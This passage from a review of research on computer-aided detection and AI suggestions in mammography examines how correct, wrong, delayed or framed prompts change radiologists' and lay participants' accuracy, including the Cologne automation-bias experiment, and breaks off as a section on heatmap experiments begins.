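The value is positive when CAD helps and negative when it harms. For a slightly below-average reader (*s* = 0.51) and a cancer that 28% of readers miss, the equations give a 66% chance of recall without CAD and 75% with it. For the best reader in the trial (*s* = 0.76) and a cancer that half of readers miss, the chance falls from 74% to 51% with CAD.

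These are estimates from a fitted curve, so Povyakalo and colleagues then analysed the actual decisions. They chose cut-offs from a plot of the estimated effects. Six readers scored at least 0.65, and the other 44 scored less. The 15 cancers that at least half of the readers had missed counted as hard, and the other 45 counted as easy. The table gives the two results they highlighted. Multiplying each change by the number of decisions gives the approximate number of recalls gained or lost. The 95% confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

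| Readers and cancers | Decisions without CAD | Recalled without CAD | Change in sensitivity with CAD (95% confidence interval) | Approximate change in recalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44 weaker readers, 45 easy cancers | 1,977 | 1,776 (89.8%) | +0.016 (+0.003 to +0.028) | +32 |
| 6 strongest readers, 15 hard cancers | 89 | 36 (40.4%) | −0.145 (−0.257 to −0.034) | −13 |

In percentage points, the loss is nine times as large as the gain, but it applies to far fewer decisions. With CAD, each of the strongest readers recalled about two fewer of the 15 hard cancers. The weaker readers each recalled less than one extra easy cancer, but there were 44 of these readers. The net gain in the whole trial was only 18, so the remaining decisions, by weaker readers on hard cancers and by the strongest readers on easy ones, must have roughly balanced out.

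Povyakalo and colleagues concluded that the trial found no average effect because gains and losses cancelled out. Their figures only partly support this. Without the 13 lost recalls, sensitivity would have risen by about 1.0 percentage point instead of 0.6. The average was small mainly because the weaker readers gained so little.

The loss occurred in the cancers where CAD performed worst. Povyakalo and colleagues report that it correctly marked four of the 15 hard cancers, compared with 37 of the 45 easy ones. These add up to 41, but the paper elsewhere gives a total of 45, which also fits the number of decisions in the 2005 analysis. If the error is in the figure for hard cancers, CAD marked eight of them, which is still a much lower share than for the easy ones.

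### The analysis of individual lesions

In the 2008 paper that counted recalls made for the wrong feature, Alberdi and colleagues also measured how CAD affected readers' judgement of each sign of cancer. They used the forms on which readers had drawn each suspicious area and rated it from 1 to 5. One team member spent six months entering the forms into a database, according to a conference report by the trade site AuntMinnieEurope.

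The main analysis covered the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, which are not the same 45 as the easy cancers above. An expert radiologist located 82 signs of cancer on these mammograms. CAD had marked 48 of them correctly, left 33 unmarked and given one the wrong type of mark.

With CAD, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a sign as suspicious (3 or above) if CAD had marked it correctly, and 3.7 points less likely if it had not. Both changes were statistically significant. For an average reader, they amount to about one more suspicious rating among the 48 correctly marked signs and just over one fewer among the other 34. Over all 82 signs, the change was −0.4 points, which was not significant.

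This is better evidence of cancellation than the comparison of strong and weak readers, because Alberdi and colleagues did not have to search the results for a cut-off. CAD had either marked a sign correctly or not. The analysis also helps explain why the effect was so hard to see in the recall decisions. Many mammograms had more than one sign of cancer, so a reader could overlook one and still recall the woman because of another. Recalls for a harmless spot were equal, at 196 with CAD and 196 without. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested for a change in one direction only, which makes significance easier to reach, and relied on a single expert to decide where the cancers were.

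False marks influenced readers too. On the mammograms with cancer, a mark on a harmless area made readers 12.3 percentage points more likely to record that area and 4.9 points more likely to call it suspicious. A correct mark on a cancer raised each likelihood by only 2.8 points. Correct marks probably had less effect because readers already notice most signs of cancer without help.

Alberdi and colleagues regarded the increase in suspicion as unintended. When Alberdi presented the results in Barcelona, a radiologist in the audience who regularly used CAD disagreed, saying "That is exactly what CAD is for". If the radiologist is right, the lower suspicion of unmarked signs is hard to avoid.

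### Whether CAD really made the strongest readers worse

The claim about the strongest readers depends on 13 decisions by six people. Povyakalo and colleagues called their analysis exploratory, and they chose the cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.5 after seeing where the estimated effects were largest. Checking those groups against the raw decisions is not an independent test, because the estimates came from the same decisions. The confidence interval of 0.034 to 0.257 is too narrow because it does not account for this choice. A proper test would apply the same cut-offs to new data. Taylor and colleagues' second experiment, in which 35 readers also read with and without CAD, could have provided those data, but the re-analysis used only the first experiment.

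The strongest readers also lost 12 percentage points of sensitivity on the 20 interval cancers (95% confidence interval 1 to 22). This result depends less on hindsight, because the researchers had labelled these cancers before the trial began and only the choice of readers came afterwards.

That choice raises a different problem, regression to the mean. Scores reflect luck as well as skill, so the six of 50 readers who scored best without CAD probably include some who were lucky. They would tend to do worse on another reading even if CAD had no effect. Individual decisions in the trial often changed between readings. Of the 196 times that readers without CAD recalled a woman with cancer because of a harmless area, the same reader did so again with CAD only 78 times.

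Povyakalo and colleagues replied that readers' ability scores had no statistically significant correlation with their sensitivity without CAD (p = 0.08), so choosing readers by ability should not have selected those whose sensitivity was high by chance. This reply is weak because a p-value of 0.08 in a sample of 50 does not show that two quantities are unrelated. Sensitivity is also one of the two components of the ability score, so a reader who detects more cancers by chance gets a higher score.

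In the published counts, the six strongest readers recalled 40% of the hard cancers without CAD, compared with 31% for all 50 readers together. If this advantage was entirely luck, the six would have fallen to about 31% on a second reading even without any influence from CAD. With CAD, they fell to 26%. Luck in the selection could therefore explain up to two-thirds of the loss, and the rest is well within the margin of error. Some of their advantage was probably real, which would make the share due to luck smaller, but the 2013 paper does not show by how much.

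Regression to the mean could explain much less of the gain among weaker readers. They recalled 89.8% of the easy cancers without CAD, compared with an average of 90.1% for all readers, so it could account for at most 0.3 of their 1.6-point gain. Regression to the mean in the cancers selected as hard cannot explain the loss either, because a cancer that seemed hard partly through bad luck should look easier on the next reading, and these looked harder.

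The 2008 paper answers the objection better. In one analysis, Alberdi and colleagues calculated both ability and difficulty from all the readings, with and without CAD, so that a lucky session without CAD would not by itself produce an apparent loss. The top 10% to 20% of readers still did significantly worse with CAD on signs of moderate difficulty. This makes a real effect more plausible, but the data came from the same trial, and the number of strong readers was still small.

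There is little evidence from other studies. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014) compared seven breast radiologists with 13 radiology residents, so a lucky score could not put a reader in the stronger group. With CAD, the residents' average sensitivity for masses rose from 63% to 68%, while the radiologists' fell from 74% to 73%. This fits the idea that weaker readers gain more, but a one-point fall does not suggest serious harm to the stronger group. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues cites an experiment outside medicine, in which spelling and grammar software harmed skilled users more than less skilled ones when it failed to flag errors.

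If the loss is real, something other than wrong prompts may have caused it. When Povyakalo and colleagues divided the cancers only by whether CAD had marked them correctly, they found no significant effect on the strongest readers for either group of cancers. With six readers and 15 incorrectly marked cancers, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the best readers' loss in the 2008 analysis was on signs that CAD had marked correctly, so a missing prompt cannot have caused it.

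Without CAD, the 44 weaker readers recalled women with hard cancers 193 times, compared with 36 times for the six strongest, so the weaker readers as a group had far more correct decisions to lose. These counts do not support the handbook chapter's argument that the harm had to fall on strong readers because weaker ones rarely find hard cancers and so have little to lose.

Alberdi and colleagues offered two other explanations in 2008. The marks may distract the best readers. Or these readers may have seen so many false marks that a mark on a doubtful sign now makes them less suspicious of it. A higher recall threshold is also possible, but Povyakalo and colleagues did not examine how CAD affected specificity, which could have tested this.

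## Experiments that changed the accuracy, timing and framing of prompts

In the UK studies, the cancers that CAD failed to mark were mostly hard to detect, so the researchers had trouble separating the effect of a missing prompt from the difficulty of the cancer. Experimenters who control the prompts can show the same people similar images with better, worse or later prompts. If people then miss more or fewer abnormalities, the prompts are the most likely cause.

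### Better and worse marks on the same mammograms

In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng and colleagues (2001) asked seven radiologists to read 120 cases on a computer screen. The cases contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcifications, and 35 cases had neither. The radiologists read the cases in five modes, one without marks. In the other four, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and placed an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks on each image.

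The radiologists did significantly better with the most accurate marks than with none, and their performance fell as the marks became less accurate. Extra false marks mainly affected how well they detected masses, while missing marks mainly affected how well they detected calcifications. Less accurate marks also led them to miss more abnormalities in unmarked areas. The trends were the same for all seven radiologists.

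*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) examined how marks affect detection in unmarked areas. A single reader viewed images with the same four combinations of marks, ignored every marked area and reported only suspicious areas without marks. The reader found between 43% and 60% of the unmarked abnormalities, compared with 76% when the images had no marks. Detection was lower with marks, although a false mark in one part of the breast does not make an abnormality elsewhere any harder to see.

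Part of that gap may arise because the 76% probably includes easier abnormalities that the software marked in the other modes. But the reader also found fewer unmarked abnormalities when the false marks rose from 0.5 to 2 per image. Differences in difficulty cannot easily explain that drop, and neither can trust in the marks, since the reader was ignoring the marked areas. The result fits the suggestion by Alberdi and colleagues that false prompts use up a reader's concentration, although it comes from only one reader.

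The marks in these experiments were far more reliable than CAD marks are in screening. If each abnormality counts once, about 45% of the marks were correct in the best mode and 10% in the worst. Radiologists who are used to the many false alarms in screening may pay less attention to the marks than these readers did.

### Why people miss rare cancers

Zheng and colleagues' cases also differed from screening in that 85 of the 120 contained an abnormality. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target that was present 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. Participants missed 7% of the targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%.

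Wolfe and Van Wert attributed this to two changes in behaviour. People who rarely find a target stop each search sooner, and eye-movement recordings show that they more often fail to look at the target. They also require stronger evidence before they report a target, which in screening would mean a higher recall threshold. The Stockholm radiologists who read an enriched test set seem to have lowered their threshold.

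Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, showed that false feedback can easily shift people's threshold for reporting cancer. Sixty untrained people searched 500 mammograms, of which 20 contained a cancer. The researchers falsely told a third of them that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but raised more false alarms and became no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

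Low prevalence may also make incorrect prompts more harmful. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues that Kunar cites, people searched for a letter T among Ls, and incorrect prompts impaired their performance more when the T was rare. If mammogram readers behave the same way, experiments in which half the images show cancer will understate the harm.

### Prompts at once, on request or after a first search

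Kunar compared three ways of presenting prompts in two experiments, each with 20 people who had no training in reading mammograms. She took real mammograms without cancer and added an image of one of four cancers to some of them. In each condition, participants saw 1,000 images, 100 of them with cancer. In 60 of the images with cancer, a red box standing in for a CAD prompt marked the cancer. In another 20 the box marked a different area, and the remaining 20 had no box. A quarter of the cancer-free images had a box.

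These boxes were a more reliable sign of cancer than real CAD prompts. About one boxed image in four showed cancer, compared with only one marked mammogram in 140 in the earlier screening example. Among the images without a box, one in 35 showed cancer.

In the first experiment, the boxes either appeared with the image or participants could request them after giving an initial answer. When the boxes were optional, participants requested them on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared with the image, but their false-alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. Kunar discarded about 14% of the responses, nearly all because they took less than a fifth of a second, so some participants may not have been trying very hard.

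In the second experiment, Kunar encouraged participants to take their time. In one condition they again saw the boxes immediately. In the other they searched the image, gave an answer, always saw the boxes and then answered again, much as the original CAD procedure required. The miss rate differed significantly between the two conditions, but the false-alarm rate did not.

| Cancers | Missed with prompts shown at once | Missed with prompts after a first search |
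| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 29% | 21% |
| Correctly marked | 6% | 11% |
| Marked only elsewhere, or unmarked (implied) | 40% to 64% | 26% to 36% |

The last row is derived from the other two. The lower figures apply if the overall rate is a simple average of the rates for the three types of cancer, and the higher figures apply if it counts every cancer equally.

The improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place (p < 0.001), while the difference for cancers without a box was not significant. Kunar considered whether the late boxes had made participants search again, but participants spent only about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first. She thought it more likely that they took a box as a sign that they had missed something and changed their answer to "cancer". They would then have been right by accident, because they never had to say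 where the cancer was. But this should also have led to more false alarms on healthy images with a box, and it did not.

Kunar's prediction before the experiment fits the results better. A box visible from the start may draw attention away from a cancer elsewhere in the image, and a first look without boxes removes this distraction. A first look would not help when the image has a cancer but no boxes, because there is no such distraction to remove. Reading the image before seeing prompts therefore has some experimental support as protection against misplaced prompts, but much less against the absence of prompts, which seemed to do the most harm in Studies 1 and 2.

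Some researchers worry that readers search less carefully when they know that prompts will follow. A group in Manchester had recorded eye movements and found that people looked at less of the image in a first search before CAD prompts than in a search without CAD. Kunar thought her results counted against this concern. However, both conditions in her second experiment included prompts, so the comparison cannot show whether people search as well before prompts as they would without CAD.

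However, participants missed more of the correctly marked cancers when they read first, perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon an answer they had already given. This matters more when the software is more accurate. If it marked 90 of 100 cancers correctly, then at the rates in the table, reading first would add four or five misses among those 90 and prevent only one to three among the other ten. Kunar recommends reading first for all clinics, but by her figures, readers would find slightly more cancers if they saw accurate prompts at once.

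Kunar's result for prompts on request contrasts with a Dutch study by Hupse and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes their system, which kept each mark hidden until the reader queried that spot. Such a system can only help readers judge areas they have already noticed. Kunar's participants saw any box in the image as soon as they asked.

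The Manchester group tested the Dutch approach in the laboratory. In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) had more than 40 untrained people search artificial images for clusters of calcifications. Participants found 67.3% of the clusters without the software and 65.7% with it, which was not a significant difference. A typical participant queried only 15 of the 36 clusters for which a correct mark was available. When a query produced a mark, participants usually accepted it, whether it was correct (93%) or false (71%). When a query produced no mark, they rejected the spot about 99% of the time. Most of those spots were harmless, but a reader with this habit could dismiss a cancer they had found because the software had not marked it.

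### Warnings, accuracy figures and text messages

Warning people about the software would be easier than changing how it works. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested this approach in three experiments with 40 untrained participants each. In each experiment, half the participants read a statement about the benefits of the prompts, and the other half read one about their drawbacks. The prompts were correct for 60% of the cancers, as in Kunar's earlier experiments.

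In the first experiment, half the images contained a mass, either cancerous or benign. The warning about the prompts was mild (that they were likely to make participants miss a cancer if used incorrectly), and it made no difference to misses or false alarms.

The second experiment again had a prevalence of 50%, this time with cancers only. Participants read a much blunter warning that the prompts were often wrong, that people relied on them instead of searching properly, and that they should ignore them. This group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms when a box marked healthy tissue (p = 0.03). They did no worse on correctly marked cancers, but no better on unmarked ones.

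Kunar and Watson then repeated the second experiment with a prevalence of 10%. The warning still reduced false alarms from false boxes, but it no longer reduced misses. Cancer is even rarer in screening, so this result gives little reason to expect that a warning would prevent missed cancers there. The comparison group had read that the prompts were accurate and that they should use them, so some of the difference between the groups may come from this encouragement rather than from the warning.

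Even participants told to ignore the boxes missed fewer cancers when a box was correct and raised more false alarms when it was wrong. This supports Alberdi and colleagues' doubt that readers can disregard prompts at will.

Telling people the software's accuracy as a number worked no better. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 645 people each viewed 200 mammograms, 12 with cancer. The boxes were correct for 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and only half the groups with boxes were told the figure. People missed fewer cancers when the boxes were more accurate. Knowing the figure had no effect on misses but increased false alarms at the two lower levels of accuracy.

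Kunar and colleagues suggested that knowing the software's accuracy might have made people trust it too much, and that some might have stopped using it. The second explanation fits the false alarms better. With the least accurate boxes, people who did not know the accuracy raised fewer false alarms than a control group without any boxes. Those who knew it raised about as many as the control group, perhaps because they had stopped treating the absence of a box as reassurance.

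In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes with text beside the mammogram to test whether people rely on software that places no mark or heatmap on the image. They ran four experiments, each with 36 to 39 untrained participants and a cancer prevalence of 10%. The text was correct for two-thirds of the cancers. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the simulated software indicated cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent".

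Overall, participants still missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them, and raised more false alarms when it wrongly flagged a healthy image. The gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger when every image carried a message, which suggests that an explicit "absent" may discourage people more than the lack of a warning does. But part of the difference comes from one experiment without "absent" messages, in which participants who saw "Cancer Likely" on some images missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this reversal.

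### What untrained participants can and cannot show about radiologists

The Warwick researchers recruited their participants through the university or online, and these people could complete long experiments that few radiologists have time for. Even at a prevalence of 10%, far above that in screening, Kunar's participants needed a session of about two hours for each condition. The same people completed both conditions, so differences between groups of readers cannot explain her results, although they might explain those of Studies 1 and 2.

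The task was also much simpler than reading a mammogram. Participants saw one image at a time, with no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the experimenters chose cancers that anyone could recognise after looking directly at them. Most of the misses were therefore probably failures to search. Alberdi and colleagues were inclined to think that missing prompts mislead trained readers later, when they judge a sign they have already found. The Warwick experiments are better evidence of how a box diverts attention than of how its absence changes a radiologist's opinion of a faint sign.

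Training may change what draws a reader's attention in the first moments of viewing an image. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists and untrained people viewed, for a fifth of a second, X-ray images containing a small nodule. The nodule's location drew the radiologists' attention but not the untrained group's. A radiologist may therefore notice a suspicious area before a misplaced prompt can distract them, so the miss rates from Warwick are a poor guide to how often trained readers would be misled.

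There is separate evidence that incorrect prompts also affect practising radiologists. *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, in Patient Care Online, describes a study of 341 mammograms led by Stephen Taplin. When CAD left a visible lesion unmarked, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without CAD. Because the lesions were visible, this result bears on judgement in a way that the Warwick experiments do not.

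## The Cologne experiment: deliberately wrong BI-RADS suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in May 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with BI-RADS categories suggested by a supposed AI system. The radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the system suggested it, but for only 20% to 46% when it suggested a wrong one. No CAD experiment on trained readers had found such a large drop in overall performance. However, those experiments mostly compared reading with and without software. The Cologne radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the drop also includes any help they got from the correct ones.

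### A simulated AI system

The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the system was a simulation. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), shows that the program loaded each mammogram, appeared to evaluate it and then displayed a BI-RADS category with a heatmap, which the reader could switch off. Because the category and the heatmap appeared together, the results cannot show which of them persuaded the readers.

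The mammograms dated from 2017 to 2019. The first ten formed a training set in which every suggestion was correct. Of the next 40 suggestions, 28 were correct and 12 were wrong. A wrong suggestion could be higher or lower than the reference category, which the researchers treated as correct.

The training set gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. Software that is right 70% of the time, as this system was on the later 40 mammograms, would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. A radiologist who agreed with all ten training suggestions could sensibly conclude that the system was considerably better than it later proved to be. As in Study 1 at City University London, the researchers designed the test so that a reasonable habit would lead to errors.

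### Who the readers were

Dratsch and colleagues divided the readers into 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and five very experienced radiologists. News reports differ widely on their experience, mostly because some count years as a radiologist and others count time spent reading mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years for the three groups. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* describes the 15.2 years as time worked as a radiologist.

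For experience reading mammograms alone, Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives group averages of five months, 13 months and 129.6 months (almost 11 years). *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), from the patient information site Breastcancer.org, agrees on the two more experienced groups but gives a range of zero to two months for the inexperienced readers. Both figures for the inexperienced group can be right only if the range leaves out a few readers who had much more experience.

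Time spent reading mammograms probably matters more for this task than general experience in radiology. The "moderately experienced" readers had been reading mammograms for little more than a year, so 22 of the 27 radiologists were fairly new to mammography.

### Accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions

The table shows how often each group chose the reference category.

| Readers | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Drop (percentage points) |
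| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

All three drops were statistically significant (p = 0.003 for the very experienced group and p < 0.001 for the other two). Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers rated an average of 2.4 correctly, moderately experienced readers 3.0 and very experienced readers 5.5.

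The figure for the very experienced group is imprecise because it comes from only five people. The published spread of their results implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 57%, compared with 17% to 33% for the moderately experienced group and 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group. The very experienced radiologists therefore probably coped better with wrong suggestions. But these intervals account only for variation between readers. A different set of 12 mammograms might have given quite different percentages, since each mammogram accounts for more than eight percentage points.

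When the suggestions were correct, readers with a few months of mammography experience did about as well as those with a decade of it, which suggests that correct suggestions helped the less experienced readers a good deal. But all three groups disagreed with about one in five correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying them. Readers who copied every suggestion would have scored 70% on the 40 mammograms. Combining the table's two columns gives overall scores of about 62%, 64% and 71%, so the two less experienced groups would have scored higher by copying.

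### The degree of bias

Accuracy is calculated the same way whether a wrong rating is too high or too low. Dratsch and colleagues also calculated a "degree of bias", which measures how strongly a reader's ratings leaned towards the system's suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The difference between the inexperienced and very experienced readers was clear (p = 0.009), but the difference between the inexperienced and moderately experienced readers was only just significant (p = 0.044).

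The abstract gives these scores without a unit. They are probably totals over several mammograms. They cannot be the average number of categories by which a rating moved, because categories 1 and 5 are only four steps apart and some readers must have scored above the average of 4.0. The scores are therefore safer to use for comparing the groups than to read as numbers of categories.

Suggestions that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because a reader who follows one may dismiss a cancer. The abstract reports no difference between the groups for these suggestions, but readers may still have followed them.

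Suppose that six of the 12 wrong suggestions were too low. The inexperienced readers rated only 2.4 of the 12 cases correctly on average, so they must have misrated at least 3.6 of those six. The very experienced readers rated 5.5 correctly, which could have included nearly all of the six or none of them. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how often the system would have led experts to dismiss a cancer.

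### Confidence and reading time

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at assigning BI-RADS categories at a median of two. They were also less confident in their own ratings than the other two groups were. Dratsch and colleagues thought this lack of confidence might have made these radiologists more vulnerable to wrong suggestions.

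Over the whole session the system was right about 38 of the 50 mammograms (76%), so nine out of ten looks too high. The City University London readers had also judged CAD too leniently in Study 1, probably because people do not notice the errors they accept.

The average time per mammogram also fell over the course of the session among both inexperienced and experienced readers, according to the captions that RSNA published with the press release. They may have been getting used to the program or checking the images less carefully. In a passage quoted by Health Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues worry that radiologists who trust such a system could "stop critically engaging with the AI results". Faster reading alone is weak evidence of that. It would be stronger evidence if the radiologists had followed a larger share of the wrong suggestions late in the session than early on.

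### How much of the drop was harm

Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. This is a serious gap, because the 59.9-point drop among inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of correct ones. If these readers would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 50 points and correct ones raised it by about ten. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about ten points and correct ones raised it by about 50.

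A rough calculation narrows this down. Assume that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the other 28. Let *a* be the share that a reader would rate correctly alone, and let *f* be the share of mammograms on which the reader adopts the suggestion, whether or not their own opinion was right. Then:

accuracy with correct suggestions = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

accuracy with wrong suggestions = (1 − *f*) × *a*

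Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *f*, so on these assumptions the drop in accuracy equals the share of suggestions that readers adopted regardless of their own view. For the inexperienced group, *f* is 59.9%, and dividing 19.8% by the remaining 40.1% gives an accuracy of about 49% without the system. The same steps give the other rows.

| Readers | Estimated accuracy alone | Harm from a wrong suggestion | Benefit from a correct suggestion | Overall accuracy with the system |
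| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 49% | 30 points | 30 points | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 32 points | 24 points | 64% |
| Very experienced | 72% | 26 points | 10 points | 71% |

By this estimate, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by a similar number of points in all three groups. The drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions was larger among the less experienced readers mainly because correct suggestions helped them more. A system that was wrong three times in ten would still have raised the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy by about 12 points, but it would not have improved the very experienced readers' accuracy.

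The estimates depend heavily on the second assumption, that readers adopt suggestions whether or not their own opinion is right. Readers may well hold on to a correct opinion more firmly, because the image supports it. If the radiologists did so, their accuracy without suggestions was lower than the table shows, and less of the drop was harm from wrong suggestions. Compromise would have the opposite effect. For example, a reader whose own opinion is category 2 might settle on 3 because the system suggests 4. This loses a correct answer if 2 was correct, but gains nothing if 4 was correct. A reader who often compromises this way loses more from wrong suggestions than the calculation allows for.

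*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included the missing condition, reading without AI. Nine readers at the same three levels of experience looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. False suggestions can therefore make inexperienced readers less accurate than they would be without AI, at least on brain scans.

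### Whether the wrongly labelled mammograms were harder

The calculation's other assumption, that the 12 mammograms were no harder than the rest, also affects how to interpret the original result. *Augmentation or erosion?* credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because the same readers saw both correct and wrong suggestions. This controls for differences between readers, the main problem in Studies 1 and 2, but not for differences between mammograms, because the correct and wrong suggestions were on different mammograms.

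Such differences can be large, as Study 2 showed for the cancers that CAD leaves unmarked. Large differences seem less likely in Cologne, where the errors came from the researchers and not from software failing on difficult images. But a researcher who wants a wrong suggestion to be believable may choose an ambiguous mammogram, for which a neighbouring category also looks defensible. Radiologists would misrate more of these mammograms even without a suggestion.

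The abstract describes one group of 12 mammograms that carried all the wrong suggestions, so the readers' accuracy on those 12 depends on both the suggestions and the images. An experimenter can separate the two effects by giving half the readers the correct suggestion for a mammogram and the other half a wrong one, then swapping the halves for the next mammogram. This allows correct and wrong suggestions to be compared on the same image.

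Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though. If it did, the very experienced radiologists would have misrated more than half of the 12 mammograms even without a wrong suggestion, although they misrated fewer than one in five of the others. Health Imaging reports that readers were also more likely to choose a particular wrong category when the system had suggested it. Difficulty alone would not make readers' errors match the suggestions unless the researchers had happened to suggest the errors readers would have made anyway.

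### Why a wrong category is not a missed cancer

The experiment measured agreement with a reference category and counted every disagreement as one wrong answer, though many would make little difference to the woman. If the reference is category 5 and the reader follows a suggestion of 4, the woman has a biopsy either way. But if the reference is 4 and the reader chooses 2, nobody investigates a suspicious finding.

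The 19.8% is therefore not a sensitivity, and it does not mean that inexperienced radiologists would miss four in five cancers when the AI is wrong. Estimating missed cancers would require knowing which mammograms showed cancer and how often a wrong suggestion moved the rating from a category that leads to further tests to one that does not. The CAD studies counted recalls of women with cancer, so they are more informative about missed cancers, although their effects look smaller.

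The conditions were also artificial. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. It classes the result as a "signal", its label for evidence from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations open. The effect could be smaller in a clinic, where radiologists may take more care because a woman's health depends on the answer, or larger, because the frequent errors in the experiment may have led some readers to distrust the system.

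The experiment also does not show that the radiologists deferred to the system because it was a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites another experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. The Cologne readers might have followed a senior colleague's wrong category just as often. "Automation bias" describes what they did, but the cause may be a more general tendency to take advice when unsure.

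### Proposed safeguards

In the press release, Dratsch suggested three safeguards that the experiment did not test. The system could show its estimated probability for each output, users could learn how it produces its outputs, and clinics could make sure that radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions.

Kunar, Montana and Watson found that people missed just as many cancers when they were told how accurate the prompts were, but those people were given only one figure for the whole set of images. A separate probability for each mammogram could help the reader decide which suggestions to doubt, provided that the system gives lower probabilities to its wrong suggestions. If it gives a wrong suggestion a high probability, the number may make the error more convincing.

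The journal published the paper with an editorial by Pascal Baltzer, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna. Baltzer urged caution about introducing AI without proper training and knowledge of its reliability. According to AuntMinnie, he proposed continuous training, accountability through performance benchmarks and regular feedback, transparent and validated algorithms, and AI that works in the background as a triage system.

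Training alone may not be enough to prevent these errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through written cases with suggestions from a large language model. Physicians who received deliberately wrong suggestions in half the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it. Working through written cases is also very different from reading a mammogram.

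Readers seldom discover the errors they have accepted, and feedback addresses this weakness. If the Cologne radiologists had learnt the correct category after each mammogram, they would soon have seen that the system was wrong about three times in ten. Such feedback is harder to arrange in screening, because a missed cancer may not be found for years. Alberdi and colleagues proposed adding fictitious cases to readers' normal work, which would give quicker feedback.

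Background triage would change the reader's task more than the other measures would. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* describes it as showing the AI's results only in specific situations where they are likely to help. Readers would then assess most mammograms without a suggestion on the screen, so a wrong category could not influence those readings. Less experienced readers, who seem to have benefited most from correct suggestions in Cologne, would also lose that help on those mammograms.

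## Two experiments on whether heatmaps protect readers from wrong suggestions

A heatmap might help a reader notice that an AI system's suggestion is wrong. If the system suggests a high category because of a harmless fold of tissue, the reader can see that the coloured area is only a fold. But a heatmap might also make a wrong suggestion more convincing. The Cologne radiologists had a heatmap with every suggested category, so their results cannot show which effect is stronger.

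Two other experiments deliberately included wrong suggestions and compared readers with and without heatmaps. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) found that heatmaps made no significant difference. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) found that readers followed about half as many wrong suggestions when they had heatmaps.

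### An online test with 92 radiologists

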